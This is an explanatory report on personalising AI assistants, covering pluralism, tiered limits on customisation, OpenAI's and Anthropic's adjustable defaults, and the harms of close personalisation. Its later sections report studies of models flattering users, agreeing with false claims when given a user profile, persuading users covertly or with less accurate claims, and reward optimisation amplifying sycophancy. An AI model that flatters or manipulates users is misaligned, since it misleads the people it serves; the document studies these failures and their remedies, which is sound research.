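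Asking individual users about their preferences supports steerable pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues define a steerable model as one whose response to a prompt faithfully reflects a given attribute, and asking is a way to find out which attribute the user wants. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also classes personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism.

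Distributional pluralism does little for an individual user. If 60% of users want the plain answer about back pain and an assistant gives it at random 60% of the time, the response suits the user only 52% of the time, compared with 60% if the assistant always gave the plain answer. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for other purposes, such as simulating how a population would answer a survey.

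Overton pluralism, which shows the user every reasonable answer, is useful when the assistant hasn't asked what the user prefers, because the user will probably find an answer that suits them. It also suits people who want to think a question through. But it makes responses longer, and a patient who wants a few exercises won't want to read the therapist's version as well.

Each kind of pluralism still depends on a shared decision. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and accepting too many gives weak positions the same standing as strong ones. Distributional pluralism requires someone to choose the population, and there is no obvious choice for an assistant with users all over the world. Steerable pluralism requires someone to decide which attributes users may choose. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to exclude hateful attributes,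 but concede that such choices can be subjective or arbitrary.

They also warn that a broad attribute can turn into a stereotype. If the only information an assistant has about a user is that they are conservative, it may express the views it associates with conservatives in general. One advantage of asking individuals is that a few questions could show which of those views the user actually holds.

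### Who sets the limits

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, propose a framework that assigns these decisions to different people and organisations. It has three tiers:

- Tier One covers content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material, written child sexual abuse material and threats of physical violence. The company that provides the model must block it.
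- Tier Two covers further restrictions and requirements. The model provider can choose these, and so can a company that builds an application on the model.
- Tier Three covers what the user wants.

A lower tier can't override a higher one. If the model provider blocks advice on making bombs, neither the application nor the user can switch it back on. The set of permitted responses is therefore an intersection:

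$$S(x) = S_{\text{law}}(x) \cap S_{\text{model}}(x) \cap S_{\text{application}}(x)$$

Each organisation can make the set of behaviours that users can choose smaller but not larger. For example, a model provider might require medical answers to mention signs of an emergency, and a hospital that builds an app on the model might also require plain language. The hospital's patients could then choose the tone and the amount of detail, but a therapist who wanted technical terms would need another app.

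Kirk and colleagues distinguish which behaviours may vary between users from how far they may vary. They would let users have a rude or sarcastic assistant but not a racist one. An assistant might express different political views, but only within liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism. A company could also require the assistant to present several viewpoints on contentious topics. When a request breaks a Tier One rule, the assistant should usually refuse. When a request breaks a Tier Two rule, it could instead give a warning or offer support.

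A later article by the same researchers, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), keeps this structure and accepts that organisations will set different limits. One developer might let users adopt far-left or far-right values, while another might permit only centrist positions. Users who dislike one developer's limits could switch to another developer's model, but they may not find much variety, since the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested expressed similar values by default. People with enough technical skill can also run an open model themselves and ignore Tier Two.

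The framework sets out who decides, but gives little guidance on what they should decide. In the 2023 paper, Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from illegal content, they have no principle for assigning risks to Tier One or Tier Two. The 2024 article takes possible principles from political philosophy. John Stuart Mill's harm principle would permit any personalisation that harms nobody else. Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas emphasise the community more, so they might ask whether a personal choice also serves the common good. These principles can conflict. An assistant that argues only for its user's politics could make public debate worse, but Mill's principle would still allow this if nobody was directly harmed.

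### What should vary

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers now train assistants for an average user who resembles no real person, and that they should instead learn individual preferences within fixed limits. On this view, personalisation is a Pareto improvement, because users with unusual preferences get better responses and everyone else's are no worse than before.

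That would be true of an assistant that always understood its users, but current models don't. In Li and colleagues' tests, trying to personalise responses sometimes made them fit the user worse. Gârbacea also considers the objection that shared assistants are good enough, given how many people use them, and replies that satisfied users have had nothing better to compare them with. This is a fair point about satisfaction surveys, but participants in PRISM-X did compare shared and individual models, and rated the individual one only slightly higher.

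Gârbacea divides an assistant's behaviour into three classes:

| Class | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can vary freely | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise | The effects fall mainly on the user |
| Can vary with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable users, emotionally charged situations | Adapting to the user could reinforce harmful patterns |
| Must not vary | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms other people | The effects reach beyond the user |

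The safeguards include telling users how personalisation works, letting them correct or delete what the system has learned, and preventing it from reinforcing biased or harmful patterns.

The reason for the last class doesn't fit all of its examples, since a false answer about back pain may harm only the person who asked. A better reason for keeping accuracy the same for everyone is that people who ask a factual question want to know the answer, and knowingly choosing a false one would defeat the purpose of asking. Fiction is different because someone who asks for a story knows that it is invented. Similarly, a patient who has never heard why a numb leg matters can't make an informed choice to go without the warning. These reasons are weaker when the user is well informed.

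### Three hard cases

A user may want no caveats in medical answers. The assistant can adjust the length of an answer to suit the user, but it should keep safety-critical information for everyone. Some caveats only add length, while others contain that information. A reminder that the assistant isn't a doctor adds nothing after the first time, so the assistant can drop it. A warning about a numb leg is part of the answer and should stay, although one short sentence may be enough.

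A system that only maximises the user's reward won't make this distinction. Suppose a user weights brevity at 0.8 and completeness at 0.2. An answer without the warning gets 5 for brevity and 2 for completeness, for a score of 4.4. An answer with the warning gets 4 and 5, for a score of 4.2, so the system omits the warning. The developer could add a small bonus for the warning, but a user with a stronger taste for brevity could outweigh it. If $S(x)$ contains only answers with the warning, every user gets it, and this user gets the shortest version.

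A physical therapist already knows what a numb leg can mean, so the assistant could reasonably leave the warning out. The therapist's knowledge justifies this, but a preference for short answers would not, so the assistant should ask about knowledge and preferred length separately. A patient who has read the warning and doesn't want to see it again is a harder case. Under Mill's principle, the assistant would do as the patient asks, while Gârbacea would keep safety-critical information regardless of stated preferences. The assistant could compromise by not repeating the warning unless the patient mentions a new symptom.

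Another user wants the assistant to answer political questions from the user's side. Gârbacea would allow this only with safeguards, because the topic is value-laden. The answer to whether cannabis use rose after a country legalised the drug shouldn't depend on who is asking. But whether the country was right to legalise it depends partly on how people weigh liberty against health, so an assistant can argue for the user's side on that question without stating anything false.

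But an assistant could make only true statements and still give an unfair picture by leaving out every study that weakens the user's side. A user who asked for the best case for legalisation would expect this, as they would from a lawyer. The same selection would mislead a user who asked whether legalisation works. The assistant should therefore make clear when it is presenting one side, and offer the other.

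An assistant that refused to adapt on any value-laden topic would also serve some users badly. A grieving user may want a response that affirms their faith, and one that avoids religion to stay neutral is in effect secular. Most people in Zhang and colleagues' survey leaned further towards traditional or survival values than any of the models did, so refusing to adapt would probably frustrate many of them.

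The last case is a preference that affects a third party. Suppose a manager who likes blunt answers asks the assistant to write to an employee whose work has got worse. Bluntness is only a matter of style when the manager is the reader, so the assistant shouldn't assume that it is right for this message. Similarly, the leaflet that the therapist wants for patients should suit the patients' level of knowledge, not the therapist's.

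If the manager explicitly asks for a blunt message, the assistant should normally write it. Most messages affect someone, and an assistant that refused whenever a third party might be unhappy would not be very useful. The limit has to depend on how serious the harm is. Kirk and colleagues give a clearer example of serious harm, in which a user adapts an assistant to write misogynistic comments for social media.

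Consent matters too. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a model should generally agree when users ask it to roast them, although its default is to avoid abuse. Those users have agreed to the insults, but a colleague who received the same insults would not have. The same preference can therefore belong to different classes in different responses, so a developer can't sort users' preferences into the classes permanently.

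### The case for shared standards

One objection to personalisation is that it could undermine shared standards. When everyone uses the same assistant, people know what to expect, regulators can test it, and anyone can check whether it treats users fairly. Gârbacea describes the worry that personalisation would replace this one assistant with billions of separate systems, each with its own faults.

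Personalisation makes an assistant harder to audit. If an assistant behaves the same for everyone, an auditor can submit 1,000 prompts and judge 1,000 responses. Repeating those prompts for each of ChatGPT's 567 combinations of personality and characteristics would produce 567,000 responses, which is still manageable if other AI models judge them. But a profile that rates 25 criteria from 1 to 5 can take $5^{25}$, or about $3 \times 10^{17}$, different forms, so auditors can test only a sample.

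If a fault affects 1% of profiles, an auditor who samples 299 at random has a 95% chance of including at least one affected profile. If it affects one profile in 10,000, the auditor needs to sample about 30,000 for the same chance. Random tests will therefore tend to miss faults that affect only users with rare combinations of preferences. Kirk and colleagues add that a personalised system keeps changing in response to feedback, so an auditor's results may soon be out of date.

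Gârbacea replies that developers don't have to choose between personalisation and shared standards, because an assistant can vary its style and emphasis while keeping the same commitments to accuracy, safety and ethical behaviour. Auditors then only have to check that each response meets those standards, not that all users get the same response. Gârbacea also points out that shared assistants already behave inconsistently. To help with auditing, Gârbacea recommends that developers store preferences in a form that people can read and inspect, and that teams of testers deliberately look for ways to push personalisation into harmful behaviour. Such a search could find some of the rare faults that random samples miss.

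This is convincing as a principle. Doctors explain the same diagnosis differently to different patients, and we still hold them to one standard of care. But the reply assumes that developers can change an assistant's style without changing its accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests, models solved fewer problems when they had the user's preference profile. If some profiles reduce accuracy more than others, some users get less accurate answers even though the developer intended the same standard for everyone. Auditors could measure this by testing models on the same problems with many profiles.

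Personalisation also makes accountability harder. When a shared assistant gives dangerous advice, other people can try to reproduce it by entering the same prompt. With a personalised assistant, they would also need the profile it was using at the time. Developers would therefore have to keep old profiles, which would give them more private information to protect.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

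OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of its rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

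Each rule has a level of authority that determines who can change it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes how three of these levels work:

- Users and developers can't change root-level rules, which only the Model Spec itself can set.
- Users can override user-level principles, but they have to do so explicitly.
- Guidelines are weak defaults, and the context can be enough to override them.

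Style now depends almost entirely on the user. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Objectivity is a stronger default. A user can explicitly request an answer from one point of view, but the model isn't supposed to give one unasked just because the user would probably like it.

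An assistant can infer from past conversations that a user likes short answers, but it should tailor its political perspective only if the user explicitly asks. A user who picks the more conservative of two sample answers probably isn't explicitly asking for conservative answers, because they may simply have found that one better written. Asking whether the user wants arguments for one side or for both would produce an explicit request. So for political perspective, an open question has an advantage over comparisons and passive inference, regardless of how much information it yields.

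On medical caveats, the Model Spec favours informing users and then letting them decide. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to raise consequences the user may have overlooked, but not to treat its guess about the user's eventual decision as the decision itself. For the patient with back pain, this would mean mentioning the numb leg even if the patient likes short answers. An earlier version was stricter about professional advice. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule against regulated advice at the developer level, so a company that built a medical app could change it but a patient could not.

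What counts as style is open to dispute. The update removed sections that told the model to love humanity and to be curious, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a stylistic preference. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so users can't be certain of getting the behaviour it describes.

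Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action. Mowshowitz thinks the October update has, if anything, widened this contrast. Still, the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 also combines a few fixed constraints with defaults that people can adjust. For example, users can ask Claude for crude language or harsh feedback. They can also ask it to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. Companies that build on Claude can change more than users, and can restrict what their users may change.

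The two companies therefore agree on the main division between fixed limits and adjustable defaults. They probably differ more in cases that no rule covers. A document that emphasises character leaves more to the model's judgement. This may suit unusual requests better, but it makes it harder for users to know in advance what they can change.

### Letting the public choose the limits

In both cases a company wrote the rules. Gârbacea argues that limits on personalisation can gain legitimacy if people set them through open deliberation and can challenge the results, much as legal systems establish rules for people with different values. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a more specific method, in which researchers would survey people's answers to a question, poll them on which answers are reasonable, and keep those with enough support. Someone would still have to choose the threshold, and a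 10% threshold would exclude an answer that 9% of people find reasonable. Polling is also better suited to values than to facts, because false beliefs can be popular.

OpenAI has consulted the public on how its models should behave. In early pilot studies, about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and commented on proposed rules, although OpenAI acknowledged that the results did not yet reflect a broad range of perspectives. In a larger exercise reported in August 2025, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank responses according to the Model Spec and compared the rankings with people's views. It found that people agreed with the rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that came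 out of the exercise.

An average of 80% can come largely from topics on which nearly everyone agrees, but collective decisions matter most on the topics where people disagree. Though OpenAI consulted people on the rules, it wrote the original version and decided which changes to adopt.

Personalisation could settle some of these disagreements. An adult's taste for explicit fiction mainly affects that adult, so a developer could let each adult choose whether the assistant writes it. Whether an assistant should call a conspiracy theory false is a matter of accuracy, and in Gârbacea's view the answer has to be the same for everyone.

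Voting works better for limits that users must share than the example of Ana, Bob and Carla might suggest. Suppose people vote on how strict a limit should be, from 0 to 10, and each person prefers levels closer to their own ideal. If the median ideal is 4, at least half of the voters prefer 4 to any lower level, because their ideal is 4 or more. Likewise, at least half prefer 4 to any higher level. No other level can therefore beat 4 in a majority vote, so the votes can't cycle endlessly from one level to another.

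However, like pooled comparisons, this vote doesn't measure how much each person has at stake. Frequent targets of abuse may lose far more from a lax rule on hateful content than other users gain. This is a good reason to protect some limits from majority votes, as many countries do with basic rights.

A developer with users in many countries also has to decide whether they all vote together on the limits or each country votes separately. Separate votes would bring the limits closer to what people in each country want. But the assistant could then treat two users with the same preferences differently because of where they live, which shared standards are meant to prevent.

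## What harm can come from an assistant that fits its user closely?

An assistant that knows its user may distort facts to suit that user, even if its developer has decided that facts must be the same for everyone. Suppose a patient believes that several weeks in bed will cure their back pain. The assistant offers two answers, one confirming this belief and one explaining that staying active usually works better. If the patient picks the first, a system that learns from such comparisons records that preference and favours similar answers next time. Researchers call it sycophancy when an assistant agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

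### Flattery

A personal reward model can learn to reward flattery even when the user cares about the truth, because its weights reflect only what the user noticed when choosing between answers. The user can see at once which answer agrees with them, but may not be able to tell which is correct. Their choices can then show a preference for agreement and none for accuracy, although they want both.

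People tend to like agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated a sycophantic assistant's responses 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The results of the user studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) were more mixed. Participants were less satisfied with an objective assistant than with an ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41), but the ordinary one also scored higher on average than two deliberately sycophantic versions.

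The preference for agreement is weak in pooled comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how far responses in three datasets agreed with a claim the user had made. In Anthropic's comparisons, the preferred response agreed more with the claim 35.5% of the time and less 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. The gap was 10.6 percentage points, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right, so much of it reflects good judgement.

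A weak average preference for agreement is less reassuring for personalisation. Some people probably like agreement much more than others do, and a personal reward model would learn this about them. Optimisation can also exaggerate a slight preference. The more agreeable response won 59% of Anthropic's comparisons, excluding ties. If two responses were otherwise equal, a system that always returned the higher-scoring one would choose the agreeable one every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among high-reward responses.

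A profile can make a model more agreeable even if nobody trains it on the user's choices. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave five models ten scenarios adapted from Reddit posts, in which the writer asks whether they were in the wrong and the Reddit community had decided that they were. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often this happened without information about the user, and the change in percentage points when the model received the student's past conversations or a profile based on them:

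| Model | No information | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the response, which may explain part of its effect.

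To separate warranted from unwarranted agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from fictional people, labelled whether the claim in each was valid, and sent them to 14 models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the person before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the cause was the match between profile and user.

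Storing a user's beliefs can also make an assistant's factual answers worse. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, tested models on factual questions after conversations in which the user had said something that pointed to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% correctly without memory and 56–63% with each of seven memory systems. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, report a median failure rate of 97.8% across 18 models, but they searched for cases that trigger sycophancy and counted a failure if any one of three responses was sycophantic. Their result shows that nearly all models can fail in this way, but it doesn't establish that they usually do.

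Whether asking users makes flattery worse depends on the question. Asking how bluntly to correct someone is fairly safe, since every option includes the correction. Asking users to choose between an answer that agrees with them and one that corrects them is riskier, because the system may learn to leave corrections out. Passive inference carries the same risk, and the user never sees the choice. If asked directly whether the assistant should point out mistakes, most people would probably say yes, which would give the system a reason to disagree when their other choices favour agreement. For those who say no, the assistant may agree more often when they are wrong. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed very open to it.

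### Persuasion

An assistant that knows what a user finds convincing could also help others, such as advertisers or political campaigns, change the user's mind. The evidence is mixed on how much more persuasive an argument becomes when it is tailored to a person.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found across four studies with 1,788 people that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. People whose GPT-4 opponent knew basic demographic facts about them had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards its position than people who debated a human. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the facts, because GPT-4 without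 them also did better than humans, though by an amount that could be due to chance.

Political experiments that compared tailored with generic AI messages found little difference. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports no advantage for GPT-4 messages tailored to readers' attributes, even when the messages drew on more attributes. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI messages shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but tailored messages were not demonstrably better than a single generic one. The largest experiments, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 people and 19 models. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods had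 larger effects than personalisation, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

Tailoring can backfire when the profile is wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared tailored and generic appeals for donations in two studies. Appeals tailored to the reader raised more than generic ones in one study, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones in both.

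These results don't rule out a larger effect in future. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, say their finding of no advantage for GPT-4 may be a lower bound. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) identified only one study that explicitly used personalisation. The experiments above mostly used demographics, attitudes or personality. A record of which answers a user chose might be a better guide to what convinces them.

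Hidden persuasion had a much smaller effect than open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), though people may worry most about influence they can't see. For eight weeks, a chatbot secretly argued against participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. If attitudes are normally distributed, these shifts would take a person from the middle of the population to the 51st and 64th percentiles respectively. The arguments were not personalised, but the result suggests that openness doesn't make persuasion weaker, and it lets people notice the persuasion and object.

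In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an assistant about their relationships on five consecutive days. The assistant had either their answers to a survey, summaries of their earlier conversations, or, for the control group, no information about them. Neither kind of personalisation made people feel closer to the assistant or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a final test of overreliance. People whose assistant had conversation summaries accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions than the control group, while the survey group showed no significant difference. The survey group also ended the study more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the control group. These results slightly favour asking users about themselves over using summaries of their conversations, but the result for plausible suggestions comes from an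 exploratory analysis, and the survey took a median of 26 minutes, much longer than a few comparisons would take.

### What a few answers reveal

The correlations that make a few questions enough also make the answers revealing. CAPE can predict whether a user likes humour from what they say about tone, and the same method can predict religion or politics. Suppose that 30% of users are religious, and that 70% of religious users but only 10% of others choose a response to grief that mentions faith. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a user who chooses it is religious is

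$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = 75\%$$

If the user then gives a second answer that is three times as common among religious people, and the two answers are otherwise unrelated, the chance that the user is religious rises to 90%. Identifying a yes-or-no trait takes at most one bit of information, and ten comparisons can carry 2.8 bits.

Researchers have measured this kind of inference mainly on conversations and other personal data, not on comparisons. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 94.3%.

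Real records are harder to interpret. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports how well a model could infer traits from the ChatGPT histories of 212 people in India. Its F1 scores were 0.78 for education, 0.54 for age and 0.52 for voting preference, where 1 would mean that the model made no mistakes and missed no cases. Search histories revealed more about gender and religion. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, 71% of participants judged that GPT 4.1 Mini described their political views reasonably accurately after two weeks of chatting. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 45%.

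Wrong guesses can also do harm. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), users rated 48.8% of a system's inferences from their phone data as completely accurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. An assistant that acts on a wrong guess may treat someone as having an illness or a political view they don't have.

Asking is better for privacy than silent inference in most respects. It can collect less, since five ratings of style reveal much less about a person than 100 conversations, and users can refuse to answer. Memory may also encourage people to reveal more. In an exploratory analysis, Akbulut and colleagues found that the rate at which people disclosed personal information grew faster when the assistant remembered them, though they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. Even when asked, a user can't know what else an answer about tone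 predicts, so agreeing to answer doesn't mean agreeing to every inference from it.

### Narrowing and lock-in

An assistant that always serves a user's current preferences can take away the user's chances to revise them. Suppose a system gives a patient only plain answers and estimates a 20% chance that technical ones would now be better. The patient's satisfaction with the plain answers is little evidence about whether technical ones would be better, so the estimate may stay at 20% indefinitely. If the system gave a technical answer at random one time in 20, the patient would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one within 60 requests.

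Assistants can keep following an old preference after the user has stated a new one. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this 16% of the time with the full conversation available, and 22–49% of the time with a memory system. Models also adapt their content to what a user already thinks. Jain and colleagues asked participants how closely a model's explanations of political topics matched their own views. On a four-point scale, the explanations scored about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer when the model had correctly inferred those views than when it could not infer them. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *DRIFTLENS* that stored attributes such as age and occupation change models' reasoning on open questions, even when the final answers remain plausible.

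People fear that this will make users' views narrower or harder to change over months or years. These experiments measured the models' responses, so they can't show that it happens. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studies a related danger, in which a whole population becomes confident in false beliefs because people learn from models that in turn learn from people. In its mathematical model, lock-in requires both this feedback loop and too much trust in the AI. Lock-in occurred in simulations, and the concepts in real ChatGPT conversations became less diverse around the release of some new model versions. The paper describes this as partial support for its hypothesis. The feedback loop can also arise with a model that treats everyone alike, so this isn't evidence against personalisation in particular.

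Asking can reduce narrowing if the system asks again periodically, because each comparison shows the user an alternative. A system that infers preferences passively learns from conversations that its earlier guesses have shaped, so it can confirm its own mistakes. But a system that asks once and stores the answer permanently has little advantage over one that infers.

### The harm of one model for everyone

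A shared assistant can reduce diversity in a different way, by drawing everyone towards the same kind of answer. Let $y$ be some feature of the answers people receive, such as how traditional they are. Its variance across all users has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(y) = \text{Var}_u\left(\mathbb{E}[y \mid u]\right) + \mathbb{E}_u\left[\text{Var}(y \mid u)\right]$$

Variation in the answers people see has two parts, the variation between users' average answers and the variation among the answers that one user sees. A shared assistant tends to make users' average answers more alike, while close personalisation tends to narrow the range of answers each user sees. Society could therefore remain diverse while each person sees less variety, or the reverse.

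There is direct evidence that assistants make people's writing more alike. In a user study, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026) found that extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. They also had models revise essays people wrote in 2021, before such models were widely available. The revisions significantly changed the essays' meaning, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

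Some writers who end up neutral may have found good reasons to hold back, rather than lost a strong opinion. Still, this evidence comes from people's own writing, whereas the evidence that personalisation narrows people's views comes mostly from tests of models. The shared default is also further from some users' values than from others', as Zhang and colleagues' survey in five countries showed.

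Adapting only tone and length wouldn't solve this, because the opinions and arguments would still come from the same model. An assistant could ask writers what they want to argue before helping them. Inferring their views without asking is riskier, since the assistant might give a writer the opinion it predicts someone like them would hold. But the grammar experiment shows that even a clear instruction may not protect the writer's meaning.

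### How well the remedies work

Letting users see and correct their profile helps with false or unwanted information. To protect privacy, the profile would also have to show what the system could infer about them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) presents a tool that shows people what could be inferred from up to 100 of their recent ChatGPT conversations. Corrections do little against flattery, however, and could even increase it, because the accurate profiles were the ones that made models more agreeable in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

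A more direct way to deal with flattery is to score accuracy separately from preference. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a test with 500 questions that require knowledge of the user and 500 factual questions that don't. The factual questions resembled topics from the user's history, to make confusion likely. With one method of personalisation, Llama 3.1 8B answered 47.2% of the personal questions correctly but only 17.2% of the factual ones. A single satisfaction score could easily have missed the low factual accuracy.

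As a remedy, the researchers trained a small classifier to detect from the model's internal activity when the user's history was distorting a fact, and the system then removed the history's influence on that answer. Accuracy rose to 75.2% on factual questions and stayed almost the same, at 46.4%, on personal ones. This is encouraging, but they tested only fairly small open models, and the method requires access to a model's internal activity.

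The same study reports that simulated students learned less from personalised teachers than from ordinary ones, with accuracy 10.5% lower on average. But the researchers told the ordinary teachers to explain step by step for a beginner and the personalised ones to answer concisely, so personalisation may have caused little of the loss.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes constraining training so that the model becomes no more sycophantic than it was before. The developer would choose the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result that meets this constraint. Somebody would still have to judge when agreement is wrong, which is straightforward for a question about bed rest but much harder for advice about a family quarrel.

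Limits on stored data protect privacy most reliably, because nobody can infer a trait from a record that no longer exists. They also reduce sycophancy, but crude limits can stop a model from using helpful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues let models see only memories similar enough to the current request. The strictest setting cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Having another language model select the memories preserved more of the useful ones but hardly reduced sycophancy. Xiang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to be careful with memory. It handled conflicts between memory and evidence better, but its accuracy on personalised requests fell by 13 to 21 percentage points. Asking it "Are you sure?" made the results worse overall.

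A more selective limit would depend on the task. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile when a request calls for factual correction. An assistant could also work out its answer without the profile, then use the profile only to adapt the wording. This would keep the user's beliefs out of the reasoning, but the developer would still have to check that the second step changes only the style, because Abdulhai and colleagues often saw simple edits change a text's meaning.
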